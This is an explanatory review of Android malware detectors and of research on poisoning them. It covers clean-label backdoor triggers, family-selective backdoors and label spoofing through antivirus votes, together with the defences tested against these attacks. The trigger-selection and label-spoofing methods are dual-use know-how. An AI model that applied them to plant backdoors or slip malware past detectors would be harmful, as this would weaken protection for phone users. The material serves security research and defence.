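This part of the vector is (1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0), and the score is 0.57 + 0.84 + 0.50 + 0.52 = 2.43. A real app would have dozens of other features, some with negative weights that lower the score.

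Drebin detected 94% of malware with a false-positive rate of 1%, on 123,453 harmless and 5,560 malicious apps from 2010 to 2012. It detected more malware than nine of ten antivirus scanners, though their false-positive rates were at most 0.3%. Arp and colleagues considered 1% acceptable because people install few apps. The average American smartphone had 41 in 2012, so a 1% rate gives about 0.4 false alarms per phone. The researchers split the apps into training and test sets at random, mixing old and new apps in both, so the test was easier than detecting future malware.

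The vector doesn't record how often or in what order an app makes calls, or whether the code containing a call ever runs. It also omits anything added after installation. Drebin could not reliably detect one family, Gappusin, whose apps mainly download other malicious apps and contain few suspicious strings themselves.

### Why features are easier to add than to remove

A developer can turn a 0 into a 1 without changing how the app works, by declaring an extra permission or including code that never runs. Turning a 1 into a 0 risks breaking the app. If the developer of the app in the table removed its permission to send text messages, the app's score would fall by 0.84, but the app could no longer send them.

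Some features can be changed from 1 to 0 without breaking the app. A program can look up a function by name at runtime, or load encrypted code, so that the call does not appear in the bytecode. Drebin partly compensates by recording the functions that load and decrypt code. Hiding a suspicious call may therefore change one feature from 1 to 0 and another from 0 to 1.

Adding features can have side effects too. An app that requests permission to use text messages automatically gets the telephony hardware feature, so it may be impossible to build an app whose vector has the permission but not the hardware feature. Adding a permission that no code uses also creates a mismatch between the permissions Drebin lists as requested and those it lists as used. This mismatch is weak evidence of tampering, because developers of harmless apps also request permissions they do not need.

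### Transitions between calls

*MaMaDroid* (Onwuzurike, Mariconti and colleagues, 2017) keeps some of the call order that Drebin discards. It first builds a call graph, a map of which functions in the app can call which others. It then follows every path from the functions that no other function calls and records the resulting sequences of calls.

MaMaDroid then replaces each call with a broader name, because Android's functions change often and the 44,000 apps in the study contained more than 10 million different calls. A call to *java.lang.Throwable* becomes "java.lang" at the package level and "java" at the family level. Calls to the developer's own functions become "self-defined", or "obfuscated" if the functions' names have been scrambled beyond recognition. This leaves 11 possible names at the family level and 340 at the package level.

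The features are transition probabilities. If *O*ⱼₖ is the number of times that name *k* directly follows name *j*, then

*P*ⱼₖ = *O*ⱼₖ / Σᵢ *O*ⱼᵢ.

Suppose an app's sequences contain 40 steps that start from a "java" call, with 30 leading to another "java" call and 10 to an "android" call. The two probabilities are then 0.75 and 0.25. Each ordered pair of names gives one feature, so 11 names give 11 × 11 = 121 features and 340 names give 115,600.

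MaMaDroid reached an F1 of up to 0.99 on apps from the same period as its training data. Its average F1 fell to 0.87 on apps one year newer and 0.75 on apps two years newer. DroidAPIMiner, an older detector based on how often apps use particular calls, scored 0.46 and 0.42 for the same one- and two-year gaps. The broader names evidently help a model keep working on newer apps. But the feature vector leaves out the specific function called, every pattern longer than two calls, and the size of the app, since 30 steps out of 40 give the same probability as 300 out of 400.

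The effect of extra calls on the probabilities depends on how many are added, though Onwuzurike and colleagues argued that it would be small. Adding 40 calls from "java" to "java" in the example changes the probabilities to 70/80 = 0.875 and 10/80 = 0.125. Adding calls can therefore lower a feature's value here, which is impossible in Drebin, but it can never reduce an existing transition's probability to zero.

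### Central and peripheral calls

*MalScan* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2019) treats the call graph as a social network, with functions as the people, and measures how central the sensitive API calls are. An extended version (Wu, Suo and colleagues, 2025) cuts the number of sensitive calls from more than 20,000 to 426. Each of these calls becomes a feature whose value is its centrality score.

The simplest score is degree centrality,

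*C*(*v*) = deg(*v*) / (*N* − 1),

where deg(*v*) is the number of functions directly connected to call *v*, and *N* is the number of functions in the graph. Harmonic centrality also counts indirect connections, and gives each function a weight of one divided by its distance from *v*. If a call has two direct neighbours and one function two steps away, its degree centrality is 2/3 = 0.67 and its harmonic centrality is (1 + 1 + ½)/3 = 0.83.

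Wu and colleagues expected sensitive calls to be more central in malware because malware concentrates on a few tasks. The 2025 version computes seven kinds of centrality, trains seven classifiers on each and combines the 49 predictions. It reached an F1 score of up to 99% on about 213,000 apps. It also scanned more than a million apps on Google Play and found 498 previously unknown malicious ones, which had over 97 million downloads in total.

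MalScan does not record permissions, network addresses or the order of calls. Unused code can also change its features. A sensitive call with 5 neighbours in a graph of 101 functions has a degree centrality of 5/100 = 0.05. If the developer adds 100 unrelated functions, the centrality falls to 5/200 = 0.025, even though the malicious code is unchanged.

### Opcodes, images, graphs and text

Deep models can learn from much rawer input. The 2026 study of self-supervised learning uses opcodes, the part of each instruction that names the operation, grouped into 17 categories. Its features record whether each of the 17³ = 4,913 possible sequences of three categories occurs anywhere in the app. Renaming functions does not change the opcodes, but opcodes do not identify what an instruction operates on, so a call that sends a text message can look like one that plays a sound. The study therefore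 also extracts API calls and permissions.

*BinCtx* turns the bytecode into an image. Every three bytes become the red, green and blue values of one pixel, and the pixels fill the image row by row. Images of malware from the same family tend to have similar textures. The image keeps all the bytes, at least before any resizing, but loses the structure that gives them meaning. If a developer inserts one byte near the start, the bytes after it shift and nearly every later pixel changes colour. Some unwanted behaviour, such as deceptive payments, may leave no distinctive texture, so *BinCtx* adds information from the manifest and the web addresses in the code.

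Graph neural networks take a call graph as input and learn from each function together with its neighbours. *Explainable Android Malware Detection and Malicious Code Localization Using Graph Attention* (2025) starts with 3,121 sensitive API calls and drops those that occur in fewer than ten training apps, which leaves 688. *IoT-based Android Malware Detection Using Graph Neural Network With Adversarial Defense* (2025) adds centrality scores similar to MalScan's and includes only calls that appeared in its training apps. Both choices limit the size of the graph, but they may leave out a function that malware has only just begun to use. Dropping rare calls also prevents an attacker from using them as a trigger.

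Some detectors first describe the app in words. In AppPoet, according to *MARD* (2026), a language model summarises an app's permissions, its API calls, and its web addresses and required hardware, and a neural network classifies the summaries. Giving a language model the complete code is expensive, and some of the code may be cut off if it exceeds the model's length limit. Summaries avoid these problems but lose whatever the language model leaves out. They also make it hard to predict how changing an app will affect its classification, because an added permission matters only if it alters the wording of the summary.

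### Reading an app and running it

All these detectors use static analysis, which can examine every path through the code, including those that run only on a certain date or after a command from a server. *Evolution of Android's Permission-based Security Model and Challenges* (2026) notes that static analysis shows what an app could do rather than what it does when it runs, and that developers can defeat the analysis by scrambling their code or loading more code later.

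Dynamic analysis can catch such code only if the code runs during the test. Apps can check whether they are in a test environment and behave differently there. *Assessing the Capability of Android Dynamic Analysis Tools to Combat Anti-Runtime Analysis* (2025) found that none of the tools it tested improved code coverage, the share of the app's code that actually ran, for apps with such protection, and several lowered it considerably. Records of running apps are also harder to get. Only 48% of the 8,172 malware samples in *AndroTruth* come with a structured dynamic analysis report.

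Dynamic analysis would make an added function less convenient as a trigger, because a function that never runs leaves no record. The attacker would have to make the function run without disturbing the app. A detector that combines static and dynamic analysis would still read the manifest, where an unused permission would appear.

### Poisoning with false labels

In *Automated Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Malware Detection Systems* (2017), Chen, Xue and colleagues poisoned several Android detectors before anyone had tried clean-label backdoors on them. They defined three attackers. The weakest adds random feature vectors with false labels. A stronger one knows the features and can alter some of the training data, and the strongest can alter nearly all the features. Against a support vector machine using the researchers' own features, the share of malware missed rose from 4.9% to 8.6%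 with the weakest attacker, 49.8% with the stronger one and 62.6% with the strongest.

The strongest attacker also made Drebin miss 75% of malware, DroidAPIMiner 80% and MaMaDroid 69%. For MaMaDroid, the researchers modified malware by adding call sequences that are common in harmless apps. MaMaDroid's designers had expected such additions to have little effect.

The attack is cruder than a backdoor. It assumes that the attacker can assign labels. It also aims to make the detector miss malware in general, and an operator might notice that. Chen and colleagues' defence compares training apps with the most clearly harmless and most clearly malicious ones, and relabels apps that appear to be disguised malware. The defence reduced the 62.6% figure to 12.6%, but it relies on those reference apps being unpoisoned.

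### Two places to put a trigger

Before their attack on network flows, Severi and colleagues developed a clean-label attack on malware classifiers, in which the attacker does not control the training labels. They used SHAP to help choose a trigger, then added it to harmless training programs and later to malware.

One of their strategies targets regions of the feature space where the model has little evidence. The attacker picks features that strongly influence the model and gives them values that are rare or that barely favour either class. Once three or four features are set this way, no ordinary program in the data has the same combination of values. Little in the data then counteracts the poisoned programs' effect on the model, but they also differ from all other programs, which makes them easier to find.

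The other strategy builds the trigger from values that occur together in real harmless programs, so that the poisoned programs blend in with the ordinary ones around them. In the Windows data, hundreds or thousands of harmless programs contained the complete trigger, even when it had as many as 32 features. The values are known to be compatible because real programs already combine them. It may still be impossible to add the trigger to a particular piece of malware, for example if the trigger requires a file size smaller than the malware's.

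### The backdoor in Drebin

For Android, Severi and colleagues used the blending strategy on the original Drebin data and its linear model. They limited their changes to adding hardware and permission entries, each of which takes one line in the manifest. They could not use SHAP efficiently on 545,000 mostly empty features, so they chose the trigger with a substitute model trained on 991 of them. The final trigger had 30 features.

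With 2% of the training data poisoned, the backdoored model recognised only 42.9% of the triggered malware, averaged over ten runs. The baseline is 100%, because the test included only malware that the clean model had recognised without the trigger. Accuracy on ordinary apps changed by no more than 0.03 percentage points, and the false-positive rate by less than 0.08.

A linear model cannot learn that an app is harmless only when all 30 features appear together. It can only adjust the weight of each one. Suppose the 30 features each have a weight of −0.01 in the clean model. Adding them to the text-message app lowers its score from 2.43 to 2.13. If poisoning changes each weight to −0.05, the same trigger lowers the score to 0.93, and the app passes as harmless if the threshold is 1. No single weight has changed much, which would explain why ordinary apps were hardly affected. (If the app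 already had some of the 30 features, the trigger would lower its score less.)

The example also shows that a trigger can help malware a little even without poisoning, so some of the 57% that got past the model may have been simple evasion.

The attack is easy to build but not very stealthy. The full dataset has about 129,000 apps, so poisoning 2% of it would take up to 2,600 apps. Thirty extra entries are also a lot for one manifest. The malicious app that Arp and colleagues use to illustrate Drebin's explanations requested 16 permissions, which they call a long list. The backdoor would protect any malware with the trigger, whereas some later attacks protect only one family.

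### Stronger results on Windows files

The same study's neural-network results come from Windows programs and look far more alarming. Severi and colleagues used EMBER, a public dataset with 2,351 features per program, and poisoned 6,000 of the 600,000 training examples (1%). The table shows how much of the malware carrying the trigger the backdoored network still recognised when the attacker could set any feature.

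| Features in the trigger | Rare values | Blending in |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 33.5% | 11.1% |
| 32 | 12.1% | 5.05% |
| 64 | 6.2% | 1.8% |
| 128 | 1.6% | 0.75% |

The blending-in strategy worked better against the neural network at every trigger size. Gradient boosting, the other model tested on this data, was easier to fool. With a 16-feature trigger, it detected less than 0.2% of malware containing the trigger under either strategy.

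Adding more poisoned examples sometimes made the attack less effective. When the trigger had 16 rare values, the neural network detected 19% of triggered malware after training with 3,000 poisoned examples, 34% with 6,000 and 51% with 12,000. Severi and colleagues do not explain why, but they note that, for the neural network, the size of the trigger mattered more than the number of poisoned examples.

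A smaller test on PDF files, using a random forest, gave similar results. With a 1.5% poisoning rate and a 30-feature trigger, the model detected an average of 21% of malicious files containing the trigger, but results varied widely between runs at lower poisoning rates.

### What feature hashing hides

An attacker cannot set every feature of a Windows program at will, partly because of feature hashing. Programs contain an almost unlimited variety of strings, so giving each one its own position, as Drebin does, produces a very long vector. Hashing keeps the vector short by using a fixed formula to assign each string to one of a limited number of buckets and storing only the count in each bucket.

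Suppose there are five buckets, and the formula assigns "camera" and "update" to the second and "contacts" to the fourth. A program with these three strings becomes (0, 2, 0, 1, 0). SHAP might show that the second position matters, but you can't tell from the vector which strings produced the 2. To set that position to a particular value, someone would have to find suitable strings and fit them into a working program without changing other features.

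Severi and colleagues considered this so difficult that they set aside all 2,316 hashed features, out of 2,351 in total. Many of the remaining 35 depended on each other. For example, adding a writable section to a program also raises its total number of sections. The researchers then dropped the features that other features affected, which left 17 that they could set independently.

This restriction made the attack much weaker. In the runs used to test defences, again with 1% of the data poisoned, the gradient-boosting model recognised 59% of malware carrying a rare-value trigger and 83% of malware carrying a blending trigger. The neural network recognised 41% and 85%, respectively. An attacker who could only query the gradient-boosting model did somewhat better by using a trigger of weakly aligned values, with which the model recognised 45% of malware.

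Severi and colleagues also tried to add the triggers to 100 harmless and 100 malicious Windows programs. They could add the trigger for gradient boosting to 75 of the harmless programs, all of which still appeared harmless when run. Only 47 of the malicious programs still behaved maliciously with the trigger added. Most failures occurred because the program was already larger than the trigger required.

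Drebin's features are much easier for an attacker to set than hashed ones, because each position corresponds to a readable string that the attacker can include in the app to get a 1. Readable features also help the defender, since an analyst can print the names of 30 suspicious features and judge whether they belong in a flashlight app, but cannot do the same with 30 hashed counts. Hashing was adopted to save space and is not a dependable defence. With few buckets, many different strings end up in each one, so a determined attacker might find some that fit. How much protection hashing gives depends on the rest of the extractor.

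The risk of a backdoor depends on the feature extractor as much as on the model. A defender can estimate that risk only by checking which features an outsider could set in an app that still works.

### Filtering out the poisoned files

Severi and colleagues tested three ways to remove poisoned examples before training. All three used only the 32 most important features, on the assumption that the trigger would be among them. The first grouped similar programs into dense clusters and removed examples from suspicious clusters. The second, spectral signatures, scored each program by how far it deviated along the main direction of variation and removed the highest-scoring 15%. The third was the isolation forest, the anomaly detector that failed against the network backdoor.

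The table gives the results for gradient boosting with triggers made from the 17 editable features. There were 6,000 poisoned programs and about 300,000 ordinary harmless ones.

| Defence | Rare values: poisoned removed | Rare values: harmless removed | Blending in: poisoned removed | Blending in: harmless removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering | 3,825 | 102,251 | 1,607 | 115,282 |
| Spectral signatures | 962 | 45,000 | 328 | 45,000 |
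| Isolation forest | 6,000 | 11,184 | 204 | 8,927 |

The isolation forest found every poisoned program that used rare values and discarded fewer than 4% of the harmless ones. After retraining, the model again recognised 99% of malware carrying the trigger. The isolation forest found only 204 of the poisoned programs that blended in.

An attacker restricted to the 17 features therefore had to choose between a stronger attack that was easy to filter out and one that escaped the filter but hid only about one in six malicious programs. A higher poisoning rate could change this trade-off, and the defender has to know in advance to search among the most important features. When applied to the full set of features, the isolation forest found about 1% of the poisoned Windows programs and none of the poisoned Android apps. Drebin's vectors are so long and varied that adding 30 features did not make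 an app unusual.

Newer work studies the same trade-off in more detail. *Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors* (2026) compares ways of choosing the trigger's values, measuring how well each attack works and how easily a filter detects it. *RAMP* (2026) focuses on which harmless programs to poison, and cites evidence that choosing those that resemble malware makes the attack stronger. Only the choice of programs carries over fully to Drebin's features, because an attacker who can only add features can only set them to 1.

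## A backdoor that protects one malware family

Severi and colleagues' backdoor hid any malware that carried the trigger. Most attackers don't need that much, since a malware author gains nothing by protecting other people's malware. In *Jigsaw Puzzle*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2022) designed a backdoor that protects only one malware family, a group of malicious apps with similar code, often from the same authors. They expected this narrower backdoor to change the model less and so be harder to find. A fuller version of their paper appeared at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2023.

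### How the trigger singles out one family

As in Severi and colleagues' attack, the attacker adds the trigger to harmless apps, which keep their correct label, and gets these apps into the training data. The attacker wants the trained detector to classify malware from the protected family as benign if it carries the trigger, but still recognise all other malware that carries it. Harmless apps with the trigger should remain classified as benign.

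To find a suitable trigger *m*, the attacker minimises

λ₁·*L*(*T* + *m*, benign) + λ₂·*L*(*R* + *m*, malicious) + λ₃·*L*(*B* + *m*, benign) + λ₄·|*m*|.

*T* is the protected family, *R* the remaining malware and *B* the benign apps, and "+ *m*" means the attacker has added the trigger's features to those apps. *L* is the loss, which measures how far the model's output is from the answer the attacker wants. If the model gives that answer a probability *p*, the loss for one app is −ln *p*, which is 0.11 for a probability of 90% and 2.30 for 10%. |*m*| is the number of features in the trigger, so minimising the last term keeps the trigger small. The λs weight the terms. Yang and colleagues gave the most weight to the first term, because accidentally protecting some of other people's malware does the attacker little harm.

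The calculation needs a model that has already learned the backdoor, but nobody can train that model without a trigger. The attacker therefore trains a substitute model and alternates between improving the trigger and the substitute.

The poisoned apps are all harmless, so nothing in them links the trigger to a particular malware family. The selectivity has to come from the choice of trigger. Poisoning teaches the model that the trigger's features indicate a harmless app, which should push all malware with the trigger towards "benign". The attacker therefore looks for features that push one family far enough to be classified as benign, but not other malware. Yang and colleagues compare the trigger and the family's common features to matching jigsaw pieces. Going by the average distances they report, two apps from the Mobisec family differ in roughly 22 features, while a Mobisec app and one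 from another family differ in roughly 53.

### Results for edited feature vectors

The researchers used 134,759 benign apps and 14,775 malicious ones from 400 families, all dating from 2015 and 2016 and sampled from AndroZoo, a large research collection. They counted an app as benign if no antivirus engine on VirusTotal flagged it and as malicious if at least four did, and they excluded apps flagged by one to three. The detector was a neural network with one hidden layer that used 10,000 of Drebin's features. The training set was a random two thirds of the apps, so a poisoning rate of 0.1% meant about 100 apps.

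The table gives results for eight of the ten families in the main test. The attacker had all the training data and knew the network's design. The percentages cover only malware that a clean model recognised without the trigger.

| Protected family | Apps in dataset | Features in trigger | Protected malware missed | Other malware missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mobisec | 48 | 20 | 97.9% | 23.4% |
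| Anydown | 188 | 17 | 95.9% | 14.0% |
| Leadbolt | 210 | 18 | 92.7% | 8.7% |
| Kuguo | 2,845 | 27 | 96.8% | 41.2% |
| Tencentprotect | 142 | 23 | 95.4% | 50.0% |
| Cussul | 117 | 23 | 91.6% | 66.3% |
| Youmi | 65 | 26 | 80.0% | 47.6% |
| Airpush | 1,021 | 47 | 74.2% | 12.3% |

The backdoor had little effect on ordinary apps. The clean model's F1 was 0.926, and the poisoned models scored between 0.912 and 0.928. They also flagged fewer than 0.1% of harmless apps that contained the trigger.

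The attack was much less reliable at protecting only the chosen family. Cussul's trigger also let two thirds of other malware evade detection, apparently because the features common in Cussul are also common elsewhere. When Yang and colleagues trained a simple classifier to separate each family from the remaining malware, its error was 0.031 for Cussul and 0.0006 for Mobisec. The average distance between a family's apps would not have predicted this difference, since Cussul apps resemble each other even more closely than Mobisec apps.

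The backdoor had a different problem with Airpush apps, which often contain many malicious features that a small trigger may not outweigh. *Security through the Eyes of AI* (2025), a survey of malware detection, notes that the researchers used fixed settings for all families. When they adjusted the settings for Airpush, the backdoor's success rate rose to 90.8%, but the share of other malware that the detector missed also rose, from 12.3% to 42.3%.

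Yang and colleagues also tested the 13 largest families, which make up 80% of the malware, and considered the attack reasonably successful for eight. For Artemis, the trigger worked about equally badly on the family (58.5%) and on other malware (58.2%). Artemis appears to be a generic antivirus label, so apps with that label may not share an origin and may have few common features for a trigger to complement.

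### Side-effect features

These results come from edited feature vectors. To build working apps with the trigger, Yang and colleagues inserted pieces of code from harmless apps into other apps. They found suitable code for only 2,171 of the 10,000 features.

A realistic piece of code rarely sets just one feature. For example, code that opens a camera screen also contains the call that turns on the camera, which becomes a side-effect feature. In a worked example for Mobisec, Yang and colleagues started with a trigger of seven features, and the code needed for it set another 24. They chose the pieces of code with the fewest side effects, but the final triggers were still often much larger than the edited ones.

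| Protected family | Features, edited vector | Features, real code | Protected malware missed | Other malware missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plankton | 20 | 6 | 88.2% | 3.6% |
| Leadbolt | 18 | 6 | 79.1% | 4.1% |
| Mobisec | 20 | 31 | 92.5% | 13.3% |
| Anydown | 17 | 32 | 69.3% | 28.5% |
| Tencentprotect | 23 | 53 | 92.0% | 41.8% |
| Cussul | 23 | 66 | 88.9% | 62.8% |
| Kuguo | 27 | 73 | 99.8% | 91.9% |
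| Airpush | 47 | 80 | 100% | 99.2% |
| Youmi | 26 | 98 | 92.6% | 87.5% |
| Adwo | 34 | 147 | 97.0% | 90.8% |

Implementing the triggers in real code reduced the attack's selectivity more than its strength. Yang and colleagues count six of the ten backdoors as still selective, including Cussul's. The other four have the largest triggers, with at least 73 features each, and hide nearly all malware. The extra features come from harmless apps, so they can make any malware look more benign. Some of the effect may therefore be simple evasion, which would also work on a clean model. Penalising side effects during the search for a trigger partly restored selectivity. For Adwo, it reduced the share of other malware missed from 90.8% to 59.3%, though the share of Adwo apps missed also fell, to 87.0%.

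Large triggers are also easier to notice. Yang and colleagues argue that 10 to 50 extra features should not look unusual, because some apps have about 200. But the average harmless app has only about 50, and none in the dataset has more than 182. Adding Adwo's 147 features to an average harmless app could bring it to nearly 200, so counting features might expose many of the poisoned apps.

The inserted code never runs, so dynamic analysis would miss most of the trigger. The researchers confirmed in an emulator that the modified malware still worked.

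### Four ways to look for a backdoor

Yang and colleagues tested four general defences and measured two of them, MNTD and STRIP, by AUC (area under the curve). MNTD examines whole models, so its AUC is the probability that it gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. An AUC of 1 means perfect detection, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

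**MNTD** trains thousands of small models, half of them clean and half with random backdoors. It gives them all the same inputs and trains a classifier to recognise the backdoored models from their outputs. The defender doesn't need to know the real trigger if the real backdoor affects the outputs much as the random ones do. The random backdoors apply to all malware, so a backdoor that protects only one family may not resemble them.

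MNTD scored 0.919 against Severi and colleagues' earlier attack in a test with Windows programs and a gradient-boosting model, and 0.862 against the same attack on the Android data. Against the selective backdoors for Mobisec, Leadbolt and Tencentprotect, it scored 0.518 to 0.545 with edited vectors and 0.514 to 0.524 with real code. Giving MNTD the list of the 2,171 features the attacker could use did not help. So for these three families, triggers made of real code were not measurably easier for MNTD to detect than edited vectors. Yang and colleagues did not report this test for the four families whose real-code triggers had lost their selectivity.

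It is also unclear how much of the stealth comes from selectivity. In the Android comparison, the earlier attack poisoned 4% of the training data, because at 0.1% it hid only 33.7% of malware. The selective attack poisoned between 0.1% and 0.2%, and having fewer poisoned apps could by itself make a backdoor harder to detect. MNTD also failed to detect Cussul's backdoor, even though that backdoor hid two thirds of other malware. A fairer test would compare a selective and a general backdoor at the same poisoning rate.

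**STRIP** tests each suspicious input as it arrives by mixing it with many clean ones and measuring how much the model's predictions vary. If a trigger always forces the answer "benign", the predictions hardly vary. A selective trigger also needs the family's own features, so its effect may disappear when other apps' features are mixed in. STRIP's AUC was 0.801 against a simple backdoor that protected all malware, and between 0.396 and 0.486 against the selective backdoors. Mixing also suits images better than Drebin's vectors, because the sum of two vectors of mostly zeros may not resemble any real app.

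**Activation clustering**, which also missed Chathoth and Lee's network backdoor, divides each class in the training data into two groups and treats a small or clearly separate group as a sign of poisoning. This works best if the attacker has changed labels, because the poisoned examples then belong to another class. Here the poisoned examples were harmless apps with correct labels, and they made up only about 100 of some 90,000. The method also divided the malware into groups of 4% and 96% in both clean and poisoned models, which would have raised a false alarm every time, because the attacker had poisoned no malware.

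**Neural Cleanse** searches for the smallest trigger that moves all inputs into a given class, and flags a class if that trigger is unusually small. A selective backdoor's trigger doesn't work on all malware, so it doesn't provide the small, universal trigger the search looks for. The method also identifies unusual triggers by comparing many classes, and a malware detector has only two. Yang and colleagues found that clean models needed about 21 added features to classify inputs as benign more than 99% of the time, while poisoned models needed 20 to 28.

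Given the result for clean models, an attacker with access to the finished detector could apparently evade it without poisoning anything, using about as many features as the backdoor did, though a working app might not be able to contain that combination. Poisoning is more useful to an attacker who can submit apps for training but cannot examine the resulting model.

### Attackers with less knowledge

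Such an attacker would probably not have all the training data. With a random 10% of it, the attack still hid 95.0% of Mobisec apps but only 49.4% of Tencentprotect apps. With 20%, it hid 90.6% of Tencentprotect apps.

Guessing the wrong type of model mattered more for the attacker. Yang and colleagues computed triggers on a neural network and used them to poison a support vector machine, the type of model in the original Drebin. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, the backdoor hid 92.2% of Mobisec apps, 20.2% of Leadbolt apps and 12.6% of Tencentprotect apps. Raising the rate to 0.5% increased these figures to between 75% and 100%, but about half of other malware then evaded detection too.

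If the researchers used a linear model, that could explain this pattern. As with the earlier Drebin backdoor, the trigger would lower nearly every app's score by the same amount, whatever its family, so it would mainly help malware already near the boundary. Yang and colleagues did find that Leadbolt lay farther from the boundary than Mobisec.

The hardest test combined a support vector machine, limited training data and real code. The attack was difficult with 10% of the data but worked with 30% and a poisoning rate of 0.5%. It hid 84% to 100% of the three protected families, but in two of the three cases it also hid more than 80% of other malware. MNTD still failed, with AUCs between 0.002 and 0.117. AUCs far below 0.5 mean that it consistently rated the clean models as more suspicious than the backdoored ones. Reversing its scores would have separated the two groups, but a defender would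 have no reason to do that.

The defender may already know the protected family. In another test, Yang and colleagues added about two thirds of the family's apps to the training set, correctly labeled and without the trigger. The backdoor still hid at least 88% of the family's triggered malware.

### Newer versions of the same malware

The random split put apps from the whole period in both the training and test sets, so the main results do not show whether the backdoor still works under drift. Yang and colleagues partly addressed this by testing the poisoned detector on 2017 to 2020 versions of eight families. The trigger hid 89.3% of Airpush apps, 87.8% of Mobisec apps and 47.8% of Adwo apps, and the rates for the other families fell in between.

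The researchers collected up to 500 recent apps per family but counted only those that the detector still recognised without the trigger. That left between 342 and 457 apps for six of the eight families, but only 212 for Airpush and 62 of 223 for Plankton. More than half of the newer apps from those two families probably got past the detector without any backdoor, so the detector's owner would have had good reason to retrain it. The researchers did not test the backdoor after retraining. New data could dilute the 100 poisoned apps, and a defender who trained only on recent apps would eventually drop them, but the attacker could keep submitting new poisoned apps.

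The dataset is also a decade old and small by commercial standards. If the attack needs the same 0.1% share of a larger dataset, an attacker would have to poison 10,000 files to target a company that trains on 10 million. A short test on Windows programs from 2019 and 2020 suggests that the attack is not limited to Android, but the test used only edited vectors, and the attack was less selective. Yang and colleagues considered it effective without further adjustment for six of the ten families, but in those cases it let through between 31% and 73% of other malware.

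### Later tests and possible countermeasures

Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2024), in *PBP*, repeated the attack for Kuguo on the same collection of apps, again with edited vectors. Their larger network missed 82.9% of triggered Kuguo apps at a poisoning rate of 0.5% and 99.9% at 1%. A clean network missed only 0.01%, so in this case the effect was a backdoor and not evasion. But they needed more poisoned apps than Yang and colleagues, and they did not test the backdoor's selectivity because they did not measure its effect on other malware. They found that this backdoor was easier to weaken by retraining on clean data than one that protects all malware.

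An attacker may be able to avoid some defences without limiting the backdoor to one malware family. *Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors* tested general backdoors on Windows feature vectors at a poisoning rate of 1%, adding the trigger to harmless programs that resembled malware. Triggers made of rare values hid 97.9% of malware, but an isolation forest found all the poisoned programs. Triggers that blended in with harmless programs hid 86.9%, and the isolation forest found none of the poisoned programs. When the blending triggers were added to randomly chosen harmless programs instead, they hid only 46.9%. The study did not test MNTD, which might still detect these backdoors in the finished model.

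Yang and colleagues suggest checking for a separate backdoor in each malware family, but an attacker could respond by splitting a family into smaller groups with different triggers. They also suggest removing features that distinguish families, which would make it harder for a trigger to protect only one. However, making a backdoor less selective does not guarantee detection, because the backdoor for the Cussul family also hid most other malware and still escaped MNTD.

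In slides on the work, Yang (2023) adds a third option, collecting benign apps from reliable sources. This addresses the attack most directly, because all the poison arrives in benign apps. The defender would not need to guess the trigger or the protected malware family. But companies accept files from strangers partly because benign software is so varied, and a detector trained only on apps from well-known developers might raise more false alarms on other developers' apps.

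## Wrong labels from antivirus scanners

Collecting harmless apps only from reliable sources would keep out the poisoned apps in *Jigsaw Puzzle*, but it does not protect the malware portion of a training set. Researchers usually take harmless Android apps from Google's Play store, but they take malware from VirusTotal, where anyone can submit a file. If an attacker can make antivirus engines flag a harmless app, the app may enter the training set as malware. This attack, called label spoofing, requires no access to the dataset.

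Earlier experiments often just assumed such influence. For example, *Analysis of Label-Flip Poisoning Attack on Machine Learning Based Malware Detector* (Aryal, Gupta and Abdelsalam, 2023) directly switched the labels of 10% and then 20% of its training files.

### From votes to a label

Someone building a dataset counts how many of VirusTotal's roughly 70 antivirus engines flag a file, *v*, and compares the count with a threshold *t*:

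label = malicious if *v* ≥ *t*.

Files below the threshold may count as harmless, or the builder may discard them. The threshold in *Jigsaw Puzzle* was four.

Researchers have not agreed on how many antivirus engines must flag a file before it is labelled malware. *Weaponizing Ground Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes about ten as a common minimum. *Trust Under Siege* (Lan, Demetrio and colleagues, 2025) required more than 20 to select known malware. An app flagged by 13 of 62 engines is therefore malicious under the first rule but not under the second. A low threshold lets in more false alarms, while a high one excludes new malware that few engines recognise yet.

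Thresholds work best when the engines make mistakes independently. If each of 62 engines wrongly flags 1% of harmless files and their mistakes are unrelated, the chance that ten or more flag the same harmless file is below one in a billion. If nine of the engines copy a tenth engine's verdicts, that chance rises to at least 1 in 100.

Some antivirus engines copy other engines' detections. In 2010, the antivirus company Kaspersky Lab created 20 harmless files, added false detections for ten of them to its own product, and uploaded all 20 to VirusTotal. After ten days, up to 14 other companies flagged those ten files, according to *On the way to better testing*, a post on Kaspersky's Securelist blog. The post acknowledges that some engines may have reached the verdict independently because their rules were too aggressive. ESET, a competitor that had flagged none of the files, adds in *Kaspersky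 Virus Total and unacceptable shortcuts* (2010) that several companies flagged only one or two.

A German computer magazine had already tried this with a single harmless file and Kaspersky's help. Some months later, more than 20 scanners on VirusTotal flagged the file, although it had not changed since its upload. It would have been labeled malware even under the stricter threshold. A label can therefore depend on when the dataset builder reads the verdicts, as well as on the threshold.

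### A malicious label on an unchanged feature vector

Lan and colleagues named their label-spoofing attack AndroVenom. It relies on a difference between what scanners and feature extractors read. Antivirus engines scan the whole package and often recognise malware by a known fragment. Drebin, MaMaDroid and MalScan ignore the contents of an app's resource files. If a harmless app contains a known malicious fragment among its resources, where the app never uses it, the engines may flag the app while the extractor computes the same numbers as before. For the original app *z* and the altered app *z*′,

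φ(*z*′) = φ(*z*), but the label changes from harmless to malicious.

The package does contain malware, so the antivirus engines are not exactly wrong to label it malicious. The error occurs when a dataset builder applies that label to a feature vector that omits the malware.

Lan and colleagues tested the labelling step on VirusTotal. They uploaded 160 altered apps. At least one engine flagged each app, and the average was 13 engines out of 62. As a control, they uploaded 20,284 harmless apps that they had unpacked and rebuilt without adding anything. No engine flagged any of these, so the added material, not the rebuilding, triggered the flags on the altered apps. VirusTotal deleted the 160 altered apps at the researchers' request.

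The average altered app received 13 votes, enough to be labeled malware under a threshold of four or ten. A threshold of more than 20 would have excluded it, along with any real malware that had equally few votes. Lan and colleagues also mention an average of 20 engines, but only their two individual case studies reached that level, with 22 votes each.

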